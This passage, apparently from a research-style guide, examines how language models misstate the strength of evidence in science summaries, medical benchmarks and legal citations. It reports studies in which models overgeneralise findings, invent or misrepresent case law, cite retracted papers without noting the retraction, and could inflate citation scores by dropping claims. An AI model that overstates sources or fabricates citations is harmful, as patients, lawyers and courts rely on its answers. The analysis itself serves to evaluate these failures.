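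| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The paper's best-known figure, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, comes from subtracting the 20 original abstracts from these counts.

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may cause them, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for Claude's improvement. They also tried only one wording of the instruction. A developer who adds "be accurate" to a prompt should measure the effect before relying on it.

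The researchers conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. With a plain request, the count rose from 51 for Llama 2 to 89 for Llama 3.3, and from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But ChatGPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, had 41, well below ChatGPT-4o. The researchers ran the older models through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through a website that hides its settings, so age was not the only difference. One of those settings is temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

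One study recommends Claude for summarising research because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude performed about the same as ChatGPT-4.5, which was counted as significantly worse than the abstracts. The abstracts contained 20 generalised conclusions, compared with 40 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries ($p = 0.064$) and 41 in ChatGPT-4.5's ($p = 0.047$). Neither result met the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests.

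Claude 2's summaries narrowed the original conclusion in 13 of 200 cases and broadened it in 10. The newer models narrowed conclusions in no more than 7 in 100 cases, so their errors were mostly overstatements.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Such conclusions could still have been much less than five times as common, because odds exaggerate differences between common events. If 40 percent of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, the figure for the models would be 76 percent. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The models might have compared better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than *Journal Watch*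 does.

### Whether an abstract is the right yardstick

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to treating the abstract, the most guarded part of a scientific paper, as the limit of what a summary may say. Scientists routinely generalise beyond their results in the discussion section to explain why those results matter, and readers expect a summary to do some of the same. On this view, the study Grawitch criticises measures how far models depart from the wording of abstracts, but doesn't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

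The study's own examples partly support him. DeepSeek summarised a paper on weight-loss surgery almost word for word, but wrote that surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated". It also summarised a paper on severely blocked leg arteries, whose abstract concluded that a new procedure was safe and that doctors could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option" with "significant benefits", which presents evidence that doctors can do the operation as evidence that patients are better off for it. The study counted both summaries equally as overgeneralisations, although the first change is harmless and the second could affect someone's treatment.

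The measure can also be too lenient, because a summary that repeated an abstract's unjustified generalisation counted as faithful. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already had a generalised conclusion. The true rate of overstatement could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

Grawitch's objection is weaker against the comparison with *Journal Watch*, whose writers also had to make findings useful to busy readers. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, which suggests that a summary can keep a study's limits and still be useful to doctors.

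Grawitch also tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this check anecdotal, and a test on one article is weak evidence. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the study with the models of late 2026, so the original rates are not a guide to how those models behave.

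### How people and models read an unqualified claim

Dropping the limits of a finding matters more if readers take the resulting claim at face value. "The drug works" could mean that it works for some patients, most of them or all of them. Linguists call such sentences generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how different readers interpret them. They recruited 192 people with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 with a higher degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also ran 50 separate trials each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

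Everyone rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. Some conclusions were generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), some were in the past tense, and others contained "might" or "the study suggests". The table gives the ratings of the generics, in points above or below those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
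| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

When scientists write a generic statement, they mean something narrower than many readers will understand. The models' ratings differed from the scientists' even more than the laypeople's did, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

There are no correct ratings to compare these with, which limits what they show about the models. The benefit of statins is well established, so a model that gives that claim the highest credibility rating may be right. Another of the 18 conclusions, that parental "phubbing" happens when parents ignore their children because of their smartphones, is close to a definition. A high rating for it is little help in judging how a model treats weak evidence.

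Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect, a more informative question because it specifies the evidence. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 percent chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52 percent of its runs. One of its explanations was that hedging, or attributing the claim too much to the study, "can dilute the message" for non-experts. Yet non-experts read generics more broadly than the scientists did. DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the human participants, with "study suggests" chosen 56 percent of the time.

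### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

A faithful summary of a weak study can still mislead if the model doesn't identify the study as weak. Polzak and colleagues' MedEvidence benchmark tests for this more directly. Its 284 questions come from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews, and each asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, as full texts where these are free to reuse and as abstracts otherwise. It chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

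The version published at ICLR in 2026 covers 25 models. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate at 62.4 percent, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4 percent. Clinicians who answered under time pressure did better, but even the best scored below 75 percent. All 25 models are now well behind current ones.

The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, which the Cochrane authors had rated using GRADE. They did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely answered "uncertain effect" and often chose "no difference" instead.

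Readers will take "no difference" to mean that someone has looked properly and found none, while "uncertain effect" means the question is still open. For example, Polzak and colleagues asked about a COVID-19 trial in which some schools let contacts of an infected person keep attending if they took daily tests, and others sent them home for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain, partly because staff test results were missing from about a fifth of the schools.

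All 24 models in the benchmark's first version got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited an infection rate in the daily-testing schools that was 0.96 times the rate in the other schools (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). That range is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. The figure also covered only infections with symptoms, but the question was about all infections. The model's answer mentioned none of these problems, although it had the full article, including the information about missing data.

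The models sometimes understated the evidence as well. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers combined the trials, survival was 21 percent higher with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1 to 46 percent. Several small studies can each be inconclusive and still show an effect when combined, and a model will miss that effect if it only counts how many were significant.

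Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies. The school example fits that conclusion well, but the overall pattern is harder to interpret. Almost by definition, most questions whose answer is "uncertain effect" rest on low-certainty evidence. If models avoid that answer for any reason, their accuracy will fall as the certainty of the evidence falls, so the two findings partly overlap.

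The researchers also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41 percent when none did. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the model follows individual studies too readily, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed, by having it answer the question from that study alone. For a question with just one study, "agreement" means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered the question correctly once.

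A more basic limitation is that the answer key does not distinguish tentative conclusions from firm ones. Where a review stated that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the annotators recorded the answer as "lower", just as they did for a firm conclusion. They discarded conclusions in which the reviewers had found a difference but were very uncertain about it. A model can therefore get full marks on a question by giving the right direction, even if it presents low-certainty evidence as settled. MedEvidence does test whether models can tell an open question from an answered one.

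#### Prompting and medical training

Telling the models to consider the quality of the evidence did not solve the problem. In a second version of the test, the prompt asked a model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, and grade the study. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 percent. The prompt's grading table may have contributed, because it ranks studies mainly by design, as the evidence pyramid does. Cochrane reviews mostly draw on randomised trials, so the table would often give a sound trial and a flawed one similar grades.

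Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and most did worse. This may reflect trouble following instructions more than weaker medical ability. A response counted as wrong if it did not contain one of the five permitted answers, and each of the four medical models gave a permitted answer to fewer than 60 percent of the questions. OpenBioLLM 8B never gave one, so its score of zero doesn't measure how well it reads trials.

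### Whether models register more than they state

Perhaps a model does register that evidence is weak but fails to state it. If so, developers could look for the missing information inside the model. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, argues that it is there. The study used 22 open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It had four steps:

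1. Tayebi Arasteh compiled 20,611 medical claims from public sources and labelled the evidence for each as high, moderate, low or very low.
2. Each model processed the claims one at a time. For each claim, the researcher recorded the model's activations at the end of the text, meaning the numbers it computes internally as it reads.
3. A simple classifier, called a linear readout, learned from 14,425 labelled claims which activations went with which label. It then predicted the labels of 3,093 new claims.
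4. The models themselves received the same 3,093 claims and had to state a grade for each.

The median readout was right 47 percent of the time, while the models' stated grades were right 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Eight worked examples did not help. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that clinical models "carry an ordered evidence-strength signal they do not express".

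The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the label "low", so answering "low" every time would have given 48.5 percent accuracy. Only two of the 22 readouts clearly beat that. Accuracy is a poor measure here, and a better one shows that the readouts picked up something. Given one claim with a particular label and one without it, the median readout ranked them correctly about 72 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

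The comparison between the readouts and the models was also unequal. Each readout learned the dataset's patterns, including how common each label was, from thousands of labelled claims. The models received either no examples or eight. Those eight included two for each grade, which would suggest that all four grades were equally common, but only 77 of the test claims were labelled "high".

#### What the labels measure

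Those habits matter because most of the labels are specific to this dataset. About 96 percent of the labelled claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that uses software to estimate each trial's risk of bias. Most of the trials got good scores, so a fixed cut-off would have put nearly all of them in one grade. Tayebi Arasteh instead ranked the trials against each other and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A reasonably sound trial could fall into the bottom quarter because the others scored slightly better. A model that rated that trial's evidence "moderate" would be marked wrong, even though a GRADE reviewer might give the same rating.

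The models could not work out these labels because they saw only the claim. One example reads "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", and its label is "very low". Nobody could grade the evidence for that sentence without knowing how large the trial was or how the researchers ran it. The models should have asked for the study, but the instructions required one of the four grades. Even a competent grader would be expected to give grades at chance level without that information.

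More than three-quarters of the claims labelled "high" describe medical practices that a later trial overturned. These claims were supposed to state the old belief, which once seemed well supported. But the example that Tayebi Arasteh prints, about locked boxes for storing pesticides in rural Sri Lanka, gives the later finding that the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning and includes the word "reversal". These texts are also about six times as long as the typical Trialstreamer claim, so a readout could identify many of them by their length, without using any information about evidence.

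#### What the readouts detected

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether the readouts depended on vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, without a language model, scored 79 on the ranking measure, compared with 72 for the median readout. Adding the activations made the classifier worse. After accounting for wording, Tayebi Arasteh found that the readouts' remaining correlation with the labels was small and not significant for any model.

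The readouts also failed when the grading system changed. The labels came from three systems, and a readout trained on two of them performed at about chance on the third. If the models represented evidence strength in general, the readout should have done somewhat better than that. The smallest model also gave the best readout, which is easier to explain if the readouts were detecting surface features of the text.

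In a further test, the researcher shifted the activations of six models as they generated text, along the direction that the readout associated with stronger evidence. This changed the certainty of the models' answers no more than a shift in a random direction did. There is therefore little sign that the models use the signal, so they can't be said to have judged the evidence and withheld that judgement.

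Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is largely lexical and that other prompts might get better grades out of the models, but still proposes using readouts to flag weakly supported claims. The median readout classified 70.6 percent of claims correctly as weak or strong. Since 72.9 percent of the test claims were weak by these labels, flagging every claim would have scored slightly higher. (Whether readouts can work in real products, with better labels, is a separate question.)

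The grades these models gave had almost no relation to the labels, so a user should not rely on a grade that a small open model gives a sentence on its own. The same is probably true of any model that hasn't seen the study, since the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to grade it.

### Retracted papers and official-looking errors

A model that judged study design perfectly could still rely on a retracted paper. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

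They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time. This result is harder to judge than the first, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true. A caveat to the first result is that GPT-4o mini was a small model working from memory, and the retraction notices may not have been in its training data.

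A model with search can find a retraction notice, but it may not look for one. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of four AI research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began using better retraction data, and it cited five when the test was repeated. That improvement came from checking a list of retractions, which requires no scientific judgement.

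An official appearance can also make a false claim more persuasive to models, as it did with the altered EU regulations. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation across clinical notes and social media* (Omar et al., 2026) tested 20 models on false medical statements from several kinds of source. The models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations that researchers had inserted into real hospital discharge notes, but only about 9 percent of the false claims in social media posts.

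The format of the notes probably explains some of this difference, but the claims also differed. The social media posts contained popular health myths, which doctors and journalists have debunked many times in text that models learn from. The false lines in the discharge notes were new, and each appeared among accurate details about a patient. To isolate the effect of official style, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both formats.

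## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

Courts regularly catch people citing real authorities for things those authorities do not say. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that it listed 2,203 by 19 October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Magesh and colleagues call answers with this fault "misgrounded".

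Many of these matters also involve invented cases. For Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT, the database lists ten fabrications of case law and seven misrepresentations. The database covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how common they are. Misrepresentations are probably undercounted, because a search is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it was misrepresented.

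### The five steps

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Open each source that the answer cites.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the whole claim, part of it or none of it.
5. Ask whether the claim is stronger than the passage.

Splitting sentences into single claims matters because one sentence can make several. The first half of "Rakoff rejected both protections, and most courts have followed him" is true and the second half is false, but a checker that grades whole sentences must give both the same verdict. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes *ALiiCE*, a method that uses a sentence's grammar to break it into single claims.

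Opening the source can be hard because many court rulings are behind paywalls. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. If a free database has no record of a ruling, a checker should report the citation as unchecked. Overall, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the inserted errors, but only 41 percent of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63 percent of the errors, and 76 percent of its flags were right.

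Even when given the full opinion, models sometimes accept claims that it does not support. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models recent decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The models wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims and 15.4 percent of those the decision didn't address. Among the contradicted claims, they had the most trouble with those that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent or a dissent's position to the majority.

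Some of these errors come from the model's background knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the opinion gave only the statute number. Models frequently marked the claim as supported, but the answer key had it as not found. A lawyer might well agree with the models, since the description of the statute is accurate. But a reader who has only the opinion can't confirm it, and the same habit would let through a claim supported only by the model's background knowledge, which may be wrong.

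The fifth step catches claims that address the same subject as the source but differ from it in strength. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, describe three forms of this in medical answers: turning "should" into "must", extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone, and presenting an association as a cause. Some words are warning signs. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that more heavily overstated claims in scientific papers used more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly", but slightly fewer such as "show" and "demonstrate". A checker that looked only for "show" and "demonstrate" would therefore miss many overstated claims.

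A system can check separately whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim overstates the evidence. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes and reviews papers, has one agent to check citations and another to look for overstated claims. Its developers planted errors of both kinds, such as claiming that a result from one dataset held for two. The agents caught all of them in three runs, with two false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the developers chose the errors themselves, and real overstatements may be harder to identify.

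### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the two standard scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support their claims. A citation that supports only part of its claim counts towards precision if no single cited source supports the whole claim but the cited sources together do.

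Suppose a chatbot gives this four-sentence answer to the question about prosecutors and AI chats:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A federal judge in Manhattan let prosecutors read a defendant's chats with Claude. | Heppner; a news report on Heppner | Both support it in full |
| The judge rejected both attorney-client privilege and work product protection. | Heppner; Shih v. Petal Card | Heppner supports it in full; Shih, from 2021, does not support it |
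| Chats are privileged if a lawyer told the client to use the chatbot. | Heppner | Partial support: Rakoff wrote only that this "might arguably" be so |
| Other courts have protected similar material as work product. | None | Unsupported, though true |

Sources fully support two of the four claims, and three of the five citations support their claim:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%.$$

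The chatbot could raise both scores to 100 percent by deleting the last two sentences and the citation to Shih. The answer would then rest entirely on one trial ruling that binds no other court, and would omit the courts that reached a different result. Adding five blog posts that accurately describe Heppner would keep both scores at 100 percent and make the answer look better supported, although it would still depend on the same ruling. In medicine, an accurate summary of one small trial gets the same perfect score as an accurate summary of a systematic review.

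The scores measure only whether a source supports the claim, so the source's weight needs a separate score. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

### From search engines to research agents

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied their scores to four AI search engines in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human annotators found average recall of 51.5 percent and precision of 74.5 percent. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which kept their citations accurate but made the answers less relevant.

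Human checking is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated it in a benchmark called ALCE. They used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Write $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the cited passages $C$ together imply the claim $s$, and 0 otherwise. A claim counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C, s) = 1$. For precision, ALCE treats a citation $c$ as irrelevant if

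$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1,$$

which means that $c$ does not support the claim alone and the other citations support it without $c$. The rule has a blind spot for partial support: a source that backs half of a claim counts as irrelevant whenever the other sources are enough. A citation also scores zero if the claim as a whole lacks full support.

On questions that needed long explanations, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fully supported by their citations. In another test, on factual questions, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall, which measures how well the cited sources support an answer. Average recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 percent, but the correctness score barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2.

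Later evaluations often use a general language model as the judge. In the newest medical study, from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Each model received sections of clinical guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78 percent.

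In one answer, Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted supported only the dose and the purpose, not the timing. When a model searched the guideline sections again, it found support that raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support to 85 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from quoting too little, which is a smaller fault than inventing medical advice, though a doctor in a hurry would still have to look up the missing part.

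The study also gives a rough estimate of how often models overstate their sources. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one genuine quotation. The researchers classed 420 of these, or 6 percent, as inflating the strength or scope of the source or turning an association into a cause. Another 2,725 added details that the quotation lacked, and some of these may also have been overstatements, because each claim went into only one category. The sources were clear, authoritative guidelines that state how strongly they recommend something, so the 6 percent figure may not hold for a single trial or court ruling.

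Deep-research systems are harder to check because several AI agents search the web, pass notes to each other and assemble a long report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source systems on 20 research tasks and compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 percent of short extracts from a single page had errors, compared with 62 percent of summaries of all the pages from a search.

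About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the last stage, when the main agent put the report together. Roughly a third of those were statements that the agent's material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues tried telling the main agent not to use uncited information and giving it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These fixes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points. The error breakdown is approximate because the model judge's labels matched those of human annotators for only 76 percent of 50 test sentences.

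### Right answers with the wrong statute

An answer can fail a citation check even when its conclusion is correct. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, measured how often this happens on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each governed by a statutory provision. Liao asked four models to reason step by step and didn't ask them to cite a statute, but they usually did.

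The models often chose the right option without citing the governing provision, in 33 to 63 percent of civil-law responses and 24 to 42 percent of criminal-law responses. Some of those responses cited nothing. The table leaves them out of the first two columns and gives percentages of all responses:

| Model | Right answer, only wrong statutes (civil) | Right answer, only wrong statutes (criminal) | Wrong answer, right statute (civil) | Wrong answer, right statute (criminal) |
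|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.0 | 27.1 | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 18.0 | 5.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5 | 24.5 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 32.1 | 21.8 | 12.1 | 21.0 |

On a question about Article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the right option in all five attempts but never cited that article. Each time it cited three other articles, and the set changed from one attempt to the next.

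Lucky guesses explain part of the mismatch. GPT-4o-mini answered 37 percent of the civil-law questions correctly, and random guessing among four options would get 25 percent right. If it guessed whenever it did not know, more than half of its correct answers were luck. But guessing can't explain all of the mismatch, because Gemma got 71 percent right and had the largest one. The scoring is also strict, because a provision that is relevant but not the governing one counts as wrong.

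For civil-law questions, Liao then added a sentence allowing the models to reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. In three of the four models, the share of responses that cited an article fell from between 71 and 90 percent to about 5 percent, and accuracy changed by less than one point. Those three had cited the right provision in only 8 to 11 percent of responses, so most of the citations that disappeared were wrong. This suggests that their citations had little to do with how they chose an answer. A lawyer checking the reasoning would still have to find the statute.

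### When the model does not have the right authority

Allowing a model to abstain doesn't help it recall the right authority. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models descriptions of legal questions from 1,000 real court opinions and asked for the authorities the court had cited. The models had no search tool, and none scored above 7 out of 100. The test is very hard because few lawyers could do it from memory either, and a relevant case counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it.

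How the models failed is a better measure of their reliability. In 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of the low-scoring answers named a specific citation or case rather than expressing uncertainty. The researchers then told three open models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The share of failures that named a specific authority fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral-7B. Correctness stayed near zero in all three. Some of the named authorities were real but absent from the court's list, so these figures are only a rough measure of fabrication.

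Almost all the models' original answers in that test were wrong, so they lost very few correct ones by abstaining. Demir's experiment does measure this loss. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets stating what the cited case held. An existing dataset, CaseHOLD, hides that note, and a model must choose it from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is right, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

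When none of the available holdings was right, the six generative models still picked one in 38 to 86 percent of items. Demir also tested four decision models, which build on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows percentages for some models of each kind. The last column, which follows from Demir's accuracy figures, shows the percentage of all items in which the model picked a wrong holding, including items where the right one was available.

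| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong holding, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | 42 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 | 19 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5 | 1.8 | 26 |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1 | 26.2 | 18 |

Jev was the most cautious model, abstaining on 26 percent of the items that had a right answer. It still gave a wrong holding about as often as Gemini, because it picked fewer holdings when none was right but made more mistakes when one was. It gave about half as many wrong holdings as GLM 5.3 Flash, the generative model closest to it in price.

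Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option and sent the rest to a person. On the items set aside for this test, wrong holdings fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation is $k$ times as bad as an unnecessary review, the combination is better when

$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0,$$

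or when $k$ is above about 1.1. A wrong citation can bring a court sanction and an unnecessary review costs a lawyer a few minutes, so most lawyers should prefer the combination.

The models in Demir's experiment saw only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself. The generative ones also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. An agent that can read the cited opinion should do better. Demir also chose the share of items without a right answer, 31 percent, and a higher share makes a cautious model look better.

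Demir also distilled Jev into Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that a law firm could run on its own computers. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items, without seeing the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 43.6 to 63.8 percent, almost the same as Jev's, and its calibration became much better. Before training, it had picked a holding in only 22 percent of the items where none was right, fewer than any other model, but only because it abstained on most items whether or not one of the holdings was right.

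A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the correct answers, reached 74.9 percent. When no holding was right, it still picked one 38 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Jev's student, but across all items the two copies gave a wrong holding about equally often, 20 and 19 percent of the time. When there was a right answer, the copy trained on correct answers abstained on 7 percent of items, compared with 25 percent for Jev's student. A firm with reliable labelled examples should therefore train on those, and use a teacher's probabilities where it has none.

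## Choosing words that match the weight of the source

A model can find the right source, check that it supports the claim and work out how much authority it has, and still mislead the reader with a badly worded sentence. A proportionate answer usually contains four pieces of information: what the source is, whom or what it covers, whether others agree, and what that means for the user's decision. Someone under investigation in Texas who asks whether prosecutors could read their chats with an AI tool might get this answer:

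"In February 2026 a federal trial judge in Manhattan let prosecutors read chats that a defendant had started with Claude on his own. Trial courts elsewhere have since protected similar material in civil cases, so a Texas judge could go either way. Until a higher court decides, it's safest not to type anything about your case that you wouldn't want a prosecutor to read."

The first sentence identifies the court and limits the ruling to chats that no lawyer had asked for. The second covers agreement. The third gives advice that is firmer than the law behind it, because keeping quiet does the user little harm, while waiving privilege could lose them the case. A weak source can justify a strong recommendation when the precaution does little harm, as long as the model makes clear that the law is less firm than the recommendation.

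### Three rewrites

The table below gives answers to three questions. In December 2026, a small publisher in Ohio asks whether it may scan books it has bought and train a model on them. In June 2020, a woman whose mother is on a ventilator with COVID-19 asks whether dexamethasone would help. In December 2026, a compliance manager asks whether the company has to keep logs of what its AI system does.

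| Source | Overstated | Understated | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial ruling (Bartz v. Anthropic) | "Yes. Courts have held that training AI on books you own is fair use." | "Nobody knows. The law on AI and copyright is completely unsettled." | "Possibly. In 2025 a federal trial judge in San Francisco held that buying books, scanning them and training a model on them was fair use. An Ohio judge could disagree, and an appeals court in Philadelphia has rejected the defence for an AI search tool that competed with its source. Talk to a copyright lawyer before you build a product on this." |
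| Preprint (the RECOVERY trial) | "Yes. Dexamethasone is an effective treatment for COVID-19." | "A preprint suggests it might help, but it has not passed peer review and more research is needed." | "Yes, for patients as ill as your mother. In a randomised trial of more than 6,000 hospital patients, 29 percent of those on ventilators died with the drug and 41 percent without it. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit. No journal has reviewed the paper and no other trial has confirmed it, but a trial this large is strong evidence. Ask her doctors about it today." |
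| Agency guidance (the Justice Department's memorandum) | "Yes. Since 3 December, federal law has required companies to keep records of how they use AI." | "No. The memo is only guidance, so you can ignore it." | "The memo doesn't oblige you to. But prosecutors now have to consider whether a company's records show how it used AI, so poor logs could count against you in an investigation. Other laws or your contracts may require records anyway. Keep enough to reconstruct important decisions." |

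The small change from "a court has held" to "courts have held" turns one ruling into a line of precedent. "Studies show" similarly turns a single trial into a body of research. Every word of the dexamethasone answer in the understated column is accurate, but a reader would think the drug was unlikely to help, when it was the best-supported treatment available for a patient on a ventilator.

The wording of a claim from a preprint should depend on how the researchers did the work. In March 2020 a French team reported in a preprint that hydroxychloroquine had cleared the coronavirus in most of 20 treated patients. They had not assigned patients at random, and they left six other treated patients out of the analysis, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. A proportionate answer about the study would mention the excluded patients and say that the result was no reason to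 take the drug.

### When to leave the qualification out

Some claims need no qualification, and adding one would understate them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, advises expressing uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This rule of thumb also works for sources. If a lawyer asks whether a federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Second Circuit, the answer is yes. The Supreme Court could overrule the Second Circuit next year, but the lawyer can't act on that possibility today.

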